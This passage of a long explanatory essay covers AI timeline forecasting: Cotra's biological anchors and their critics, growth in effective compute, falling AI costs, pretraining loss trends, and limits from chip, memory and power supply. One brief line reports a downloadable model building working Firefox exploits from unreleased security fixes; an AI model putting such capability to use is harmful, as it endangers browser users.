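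She put the most weight on the brain-sized networks. She assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, the usual proportion in the AI models of the time. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from experiments with existing models. The total is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

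The middle term is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. This feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

A total of 10³¹ FLOP is enough for 10¹⁵ seconds (32 million years) of experience, or about three seconds per weight. If each example took a year instead of a second, the total would be about 30 million times larger, at 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

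For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a small worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared. The large brains of recent animals hardly affect the total, since all humans alive today add less than 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

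Another anchor, based on the genome, assumed a network with only 7.5 × 10⁸ adjustable numbers, one for each byte of human DNA, but with horizons of 1 to 32 years. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, because each number would have to take part in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100. She also calculated that, if this approach worked, training a mouse-sized network to learn new skills quickly would cost only about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn complex games within minutes, which suggested to her that there was no such shortcut.

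Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and training methods. This gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a range of 2036 to 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of it arriving by 2031 at 10%.

### The training runs of 2025 and 2026

Developers passed the unadjusted lifetime figure several years ago. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three lifetimes. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. That is half of Cotra's adjusted figure, but the smallest total for a brain-sized network is 20,000 times larger.

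The leading companies do not publish training computation totals for their 2026 models, so their spending is the best guide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If a company spent $4 billion training one model, rented H100 chips at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, it would get about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure. This only indicates what such a company could afford, because outsiders do not know how it divides its spending between training, experiments and serving customers.

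GPT-3's training used a third of a human lifetime's computation if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or three lifetimes' worth at Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The resulting model was far less capable than an adult, so the methods of 2020 could not turn a childhood's worth of computation into adult ability. Brains do this, so some method can, but researchers disagree about whether engineers should expect to find one.

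### Whether to count evolution

Byrnes argues for the lifetime total because he thinks evolution did the work of programmers writing a learning algorithm, and only what happens after birth corresponds to training. If researchers worked out the brain's learning algorithm and programmed it, running it should take about as much computation as a childhood, which he puts at 10²³ FLOP at most. They would need more than one attempt to get the design right, but a hundred full-length attempts would still take only 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's training.

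The objection is that a newborn's brain isn't a blank network. As Zador stressed, much animal behaviour is innate, so evolution must have supplied some of the content as well as the algorithm. The genome has room for only a little of that content, but even short instructions can be hard to find. A 20-digit lock combination fits in nine bytes, yet someone guessing blindly could need 10²⁰ attempts to find it, while someone who understands the lock may need only one.

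The fair comparison therefore depends on how much the builder knows. A builder with a complete account of the brain would already have the design that evolution found and would not need to repeat the search, so the lifetime figure would be a reasonable guide. Without that account, AI developers have to search for good designs themselves, though they have some advantages over evolution. They can reason about why a design failed, and they can train on text, which records much of what people have learned.

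Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the anchors in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits. Evolution would be the natural upper limit, since it certainly produced human intelligence. However, the figure of 10⁴¹ covers only the computation in animals' brains. A computer that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the bodies, food and predators that decided which animals survived, and this could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

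Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about one from a total for the other. A new method can make a task feasible when no affordable amount of computation would have been enough before, much as people could build working aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900.

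Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky, with some embarrassment, suggested that a biological estimate for training, if one had to make it, should lie somewhere between the figures for evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and for a childhood, in which an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to move AI from the first kind of process towards the second. The figures are 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution and 10²⁴ for a childhood, and his point is roughly that a range of seventeen orders of magnitude rules out very little.

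### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's forecast combines the anchors with an estimate of how quickly "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation developers can use, multiplied by the improvement in what their methods get out of it. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth estimate with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Crox was assessing a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, who had added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, but most of the criticisms apply to both versions.

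Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how fast spending would rise and how fast computation would get cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, which has also increased. Their largest error was about training methods, which they expected to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score than on general ability. Later research suggested instead that progress had been faster on the hardest tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less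 time on this part of the model than on any other.

Together, these errors led Cotra and Davidson to expect effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. More computation alone accounted for a factor of 3.6, as much as they had expected from all sources of growth combined. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at their rate and less than 12 at the actual one. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

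Other critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, though his main example was Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed correctly that methods would improve faster. He also objected that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the rate of improvement and the fall in computing prices, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

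Astral Codex Ten also credits Cotra with the broader assumption that AI would improve through more computation and steady, measurable gains in efficiency. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method too drastic to measure this way, and none had come by early 2026. But his argument that human-level AI would arrive well before the 2050s now looks right. He had reasoned that either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would replace them.

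The anchors themselves have had a much weaker test. Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because by February 2026 models could do tasks that take people hours but were still not human-level AI. That argument conflates the length of a task a model can complete with the delay before its trainers learn whether a change helped. A model trained mostly on quick feedback may still manage long tasks. The retrospective argues more convincingly that the choice of anchor matters less than it appears to. Removing all the anchors except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the extremes cancel out.

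By 2022, Cotra had brought her own date forward to 2040. In November 2026, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if AI's speed-up of AI research compounds.

### Cheaper training and cheaper running

If training methods improve threefold a year, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that would have taken 10³¹ FLOP to train in 2020 would take only 4 × 10²⁸ five years later, even if we had learned nothing more about the brain. The rate is very uncertain, though. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 2 to 22 months, an improvement of between 1.5 and 64 times a year. It also found that better methods had contributed less to the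 progress of language models than the increase in computation had.

Reports that AI is getting cheaper often concern the price of using a finished model, not the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

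The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Some of the fall may therefore reflect smaller profit margins rather than less computation.

They also found that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computation has. They measure speed as the rate of proportional change, which implies that computation gets only about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Cheaper hardware therefore explains a small part of the 13-fold fall, and the remaining factor of 8 or 9 must come from smaller and better models, more efficient software and competition.

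| | Annual fall |
|---|---|
| Price of computation (Roodman and Bye) | about 1.5-fold |
| Computation to train a model to a given performance (Astral Codex Ten, from Epoch AI's data) | about 3-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score with a finished model (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold |

Reducing the computation needed to run a model can even require more computation to train it. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, has 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-3, but needs 22 times less for each token it writes, and it does better on most tests. Developers also train small models to imitate the answers of large ones. The small models are cheap to run, but someone must first pay to train the large ones. A 13-fold fall in running costs therefore doesn't mean that giving a machine an ability for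 the first time has become 13 times cheaper.

Other ways of measuring prices give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of price falls, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of a given quality of AI roughly halved each year. That is much slower than 13-fold, partly because Zhu looked at the whole market and not just the cheapest model for each score. The price per completed task, which would matter most to a company deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine, had stopped falling because newer models write long chains of reasoning and so use more tokens per task.

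### Faster falls in pretraining loss

The best public evidence on how training itself has changed comes from OpenAI. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, to help developers agree on safety standards.

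In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means a model gives the correct next token about 17% more probability on average.

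A developer can lower a model's loss by spending more on training, so a lower loss does not show that training has become cheaper. OpenAI's spending on computation has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the losses were published without the amount of computation used for each model. The break in the trend could therefore reflect better methods, larger training runs or both.

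The improvement might also be a one-off. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research and its unused computing power at once. The data fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

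The models did improve during the flat years, through a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in that stage, such as how to solve science problems and write code. Anthropic's chief science officer also points out this limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

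Training a model with reinforcement learning also involves running it to generate a huge number of attempts, so anything that makes the model cheaper to run makes this stage of training cheaper too.

The gains from better methods are also hard to separate from the gains from more hardware, because many methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The design might save 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Someone who compared only the large runs would credit the whole gain to the new method, although a developer with a small computer would gain little from it. Because a method's benefit can depend on scale and nobody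 has tested any method at 10³¹ FLOP, it is risky to extrapolate a threefold annual improvement to a training run of that size.

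## What chip manufacturing can supply

The smallest of Cotra's totals for training a brain-sized network is 10³¹ FLOP. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 worked on that training run at 40% of its peak speed, it would take about 19 years. Whether anyone could do it sooner depends partly on how fast a handful of companies can make more chips.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia's H100 has a processor die of 814 square millimetres, surrounded by six places for high-bandwidth memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*, the standard version has 16-gigabyte memory stacks in five of those places, 80 gigabytes in total, and a blank die in the sixth.

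Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI processors but do not manufacture them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of these designs. TSMC builds the processors in layers on a silicon wafer. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of very short-wavelength light onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then remove material according to the pattern. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which can produce features smaller than a virus.

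Three other companies make the memory and ship it to TSMC for packaging. TSMC joins the memory stacks to the processor by a method it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into so small a space. Other companies build the finished packages into servers and install them in data centres.

| Step | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
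| EUV lithography machines | ASML |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

Huawei is the exception because United States export controls restrict its access to TSMC. It relies instead on a separate manufacturing chain, which produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

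### The scarcest component

An AI chip needs all of its inputs, so production can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), that input was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big American chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest input during 2025.

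High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was still the scarcest input to AI hardware in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated HBM as the limit on how much AI hardware the industry could produce.

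Market shares are weaker evidence of a shortage than the offers to pay for factories. Epoch AI calculated that the four designers bought over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the output of the most advanced processor factories. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so the designers' share of them would be high even if supply were plentiful.

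AI companies' low share of processor output still lets them get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. They will have less room to do this as their share grows. Nvidia's Rubin needs TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects advanced processor capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of component costs, partly because newer chips have more of it. Nvidia's B300, a later version of Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the previous generation's H200.

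### Making HBM

HBM is made of DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and laptops use. A DRAM die stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. To build HBM, a factory makes thousands of holes through each die and fills them with metal. It then thins the dies and bonds them in a stack on a base die that communicates with the processor. *Advanced Packaging*, a guide to the industry, describes stacks 12 dies high. Because the metal connections run straight through the stack, a very large number of bits can leave it at once.

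Stacking makes faults expensive, since one bad layer can ruin the rest. If each layer in a 12-die stack has a 99% chance of working after bonding, 89% of the stacks will work, but at 95% only 54% will. Manufacturers test the dies before they stack them, but the bonding can also fail.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary memory compete for the same factories and wafers. Micron has said that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. Storing a brain's synaptic strengths would take about 59 terabytes, according to the estimate based on rat hippocampus. Making that much HBM would use as much wafer area as about 177 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 11,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

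AI demand therefore raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That December, a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The same month, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Early in 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in one quarter. Such prices also give manufacturers less reason to switch more factories to HBM.

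The output of AI chips has kept growing quickly despite the shortage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin and had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

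### How many brains the world's chips could match

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI measures the world's computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

By the end of 2025 the world had about 21 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and estimates that they make up about 40% of the world's supply. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s, which gives the total of 21 million. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives almost the same total, 21.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a figure of more than 15 million in January 2026, but the data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete.

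These chips have a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10²² operations a second. Dividing that by an estimate of the brain's speed gives a number of "brain equivalents".

Multiplying the number of chips of each type by the memory per chip gives a rough total of 2 million terabytes of memory, or about 100 gigabytes for each of the 20 million chips. Epoch AI estimates the chips' total memory bandwidth at 68 to 75 million terabytes a second.

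| What one brain is assumed to need | Brain equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 4.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 42 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 420,000 |
| 59 terabytes of memory, for synaptic strengths | 34,000 |
| 520 terabytes of memory, for strengths and targets | 3,800 |
| 100,000 terabytes a second of bandwidth, to update every synapse each millisecond | 700 |

The highest and lowest counts for the same chips differ by a factor of six million. If each brain-like machine has to keep 59 terabytes in fast memory, the world would run out of memory long before it ran out of computing power. Computing power would run out first only if a brain needed more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

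However, a machine might need less HBM. If it reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, it could keep many of its weights in ordinary memory, which is slower but much more plentiful. It might also need far fewer weights. If each machine needed 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's corrected limit for the brain's knowledge, the same chips could hold 20 million of them.

Holding all 59 terabytes in HBM would also be expensive. It would take 205 B300 chips, which would cost almost $9 million at Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 each. The chips would draw up to 290 kilowatts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips.

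The counts assume that every chip runs at its peak speed, but large brain simulations run far below peak. The human-scale simulation on LineShine reached 1% of peak, and at that rate 42 million brain equivalents would become 420,000. The estimates of chip sales are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and some of the chips had not yet been installed.

These chips also cannot all work together as one machine, so the largest data centre is a better guide to what a single project could use. In mid-2026 that was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its peak speed is about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, enough for 1.4 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If each neuron needed its own seven-layer network, as in the study by Beniaguev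 and colleagues, the site would not be fast enough for one brain.

A count of brain equivalents also does not account for whether anyone has the software. The chips of 2025 could not do the work of 42 million people, let alone 4.2 billion. Li and Bye instead estimate how many copies of existing AI systems the hardware could run. From projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027, they estimated how many chips manufacturers could produce. By their estimate, the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running on the most capable models, or billions running on cheaper ones.

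Those numbers are far higher than 34,000 partly because many agents can share one copy of a model's weights. The estimate doesn't show how many people the agents could replace, because that depends on what they can do and how reliably they do it.

The growth rate depends on the measure. Computing power rose 2.6-fold in a year, but the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The second measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. If the 2.6-fold rate held through 2026, the world would have about 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, or 110 million brain equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

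### Electricity and finance

AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but the computing power a dollar buys grows at about the same rate. A dollar spent on chips therefore buys hardware that draws about as much power as before, according to Epoch AI. Demand for electricity will keep growing as long as spending on chips does.

*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that, under governments' stated policies, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The article adds that the agency sees growth held back by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland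 far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect developers to build all of them.

Electricity may therefore limit where and when companies can use their chips, even though memory limits how many they can get. Li and Bye's estimate covers only the memory limit, and they acknowledge that slow construction could delay when the hardware is used.

Money could also become a limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Companies can borrow to cover the difference, but not indefinitely. They also have to keep replacing their chips to train the best models, because the typical leading chip stops being used for that work about four years after its release.

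So far, demand has given them a reason to keep spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let AI models run with less memory, thinks hardware progress will stop before machines match people. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

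He starts from the fact that moving data farther takes more time and energy, so a chip cannot simply add more memory and stay equally fast. He argues that the computing power a dollar buys in a GPU peaked around 2018. In his view, later gains came from one-time improvements, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and numbers with fewer bits. He expected better ways of connecting chips in racks to keep helping until about 2026 or 2027.

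The economic part of the argument is that steady progress in AI takes exponentially more resources. Developers could afford this while hardware was improving exponentially. Once that improvement stops, each further step costs much more than the last, and spending cannot keep up for long.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu agreed that computation has physical limits but argued that AI is still far from them, because developers leave much of their hardware's computing capacity unused. He estimated that recent training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, used only about 20% of the chips' peak speed. He also pointed out that the models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older chips and in smaller clusters than companies were then installing.

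DeepSeek's own figures support the estimate of 20%. The company reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main stage of training, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, or 17% of the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Some of the work needed more precise numbers, which the chip processes more slowly, so the chips could not have averaged their full 8-bit speed.

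Evidence from 2026 counts against Dettmers's claim that GPUs stopped giving better value in 2018. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Shorter numbers cannot explain this improvement, because Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves the result unchanged.

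Dettmers has a stronger case for doubting that shorter numbers will bring future gains. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Rubin gained more speed with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so part of its advantage may be hard to repeat.

Some of the best evidence for Fu comes from running models rather than training them. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that an AMD chip, the MI355X, produced 192 tokens a second with one model in February 2026. In May, after programmers made three software changes, the same chip and model produced 3,660 tokens a second, 19 times as many. A gain that large also shows how poor the original software was, so similar gains shouldn't be expected every few months.

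The same article reports that a Blackwell chip produced 4.4 times as many tokens in a rack of 72 linked chips as in a standard server with eight. This shows that chips had unused computing power, as Fu argued. But Dettmers expected this kind of improvement to run out by 2027, and it is too early to say whether he was right.

Dettmers had already been pessimistic about manufacturing as a PhD student, when he wrote in a forum comment that silicon could never match the density of the brain's computation because it would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even if heat were not a problem. He added that memory with a few extra layers was so hard to make reliably that it was barely worth producing. Manufacturers now stack 12 layers and cannot meet the demand. He may still be right about density, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain, so it does not need to be as dense.

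The economic argument has held up better than the claim about GPUs. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much as it did a year earlier, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. Companies cannot sustain that for long if their revenue grows more slowly. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only as fast as chips improved.

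There was little sign of such a slowdown in 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the later rate of 2.6-fold a year is also above the forecast. AI also kept improving, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general ability, scoring above the earlier trend.

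A halt in hardware progress would not be enough to prove Dettmers's conclusion. One H100 already has about twice the peak arithmetic speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough for the brain's tasks, so running a machine that matches the brain might require only better software. A halt could matter much more for training. At 40% of peak speed, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Cotra's adjusted figure for a human lifetime, in about 17 hours. But if training takes 10³¹ FLOP, developers would need far more chips or much better methods.

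## Capable machines built without a theory of the brain

Companies built the AI systems of 2026 without a theory of the brain, and they cannot fully explain how those systems work. Conversely, a complete theory of the brain might not enable engineers to build a machine that matches it.

### How training finds weights nobody designed

The simplest example is a network with one weight. Suppose a program should turn 2 into 6, and it works out its answer by multiplying the input by a weight that starts at 1. Its first answer is 2, which is 4 too low. Squaring the error gives a loss of 16. The program then calculates the slope, meaning how fast the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. Here the slope is −16, so a larger weight would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent changes the weight by this rule:

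new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984. It settles at 3, although nobody wrote an instruction to multiply by 3.

Developers train a language model in much the same way, but the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the training program calculates a slope for every weight. Grammar, historical facts and the rules of chess all help to predict text, so the weights gradually come to reflect them. But few weights have a function as clear as multiplying by 3, because each one affects a vast number of predictions.

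Developers know the network's layout, the data, the loss and the rule for changing the weights, but they find out what the network can do mainly by testing it afterwards. Reinforcement learning leaves even more to the training process, because developers specify only what counts as success, such as a program that passes its tests. Testing is also becoming less dependable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

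### Software and mathematics

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program. The model can run the original and read its documentation, but it cannot see the code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output in every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a table of memorised answers would fail.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that by July 2026 models had rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and scored over 99% on four more.

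The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code during training. But they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it probably does not explain most of the results.

Models can also find weaknesses in widely used software. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

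In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's benchmarks now include research problems that professional mathematicians had not solved when Epoch AI collected them.

Software and mathematics suit this way of building machines because a computer can often check the answer. Developers can let a model make millions of attempts and strengthen whatever worked, without knowing how a good programmer or mathematician thinks. The method is harder to use where checking is slow or a matter of judgement.

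### Learning from little data

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 300 million tokens of language by the age of 20. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 49,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also learn by looking. At 10 million bits a second, the eye would send the brain about 500 terabytes over those 20 years, compared with about 65 terabytes of training text for DeepSeek-V3. But people born blind also learn to speak, so sight cannot explain how people learn language from so many fewer tokens.

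A trained model can learn a new task from far less data than it took to train, but people may still learn more from a few attempts. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, an article for a Japanese puzzle-game site, describes an experiment in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Within about ten matches, most had begun to plan ahead instead of just taking the move with the largest immediate gain. Of the 32 students, 29 improved on measures of how they chose their moves. The researchers gave the same games to four kinds of AI agent designed to improve through experience. The agents' gains were brief and inconsistent. They reflected on their matches but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in play.

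Some of this weakness comes from the software around a model. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a version of ARC, a family of tests made of unfamiliar puzzles. The testing program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, eventually, its record of earlier moves. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

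More chips would let developers train larger networks or go over the same text more often, which helps up to a point but would not by itself enable a model to learn language from 300 million tokens, as a child can. The remaining difference seems to lie in the learning method. Knowledge of the brain could be especially valuable here, because the brain is the only system known to learn language from so little data. Part of its advantage may come from the genome, though, in which case the learning rule alone would not be enough.

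### Learning after training

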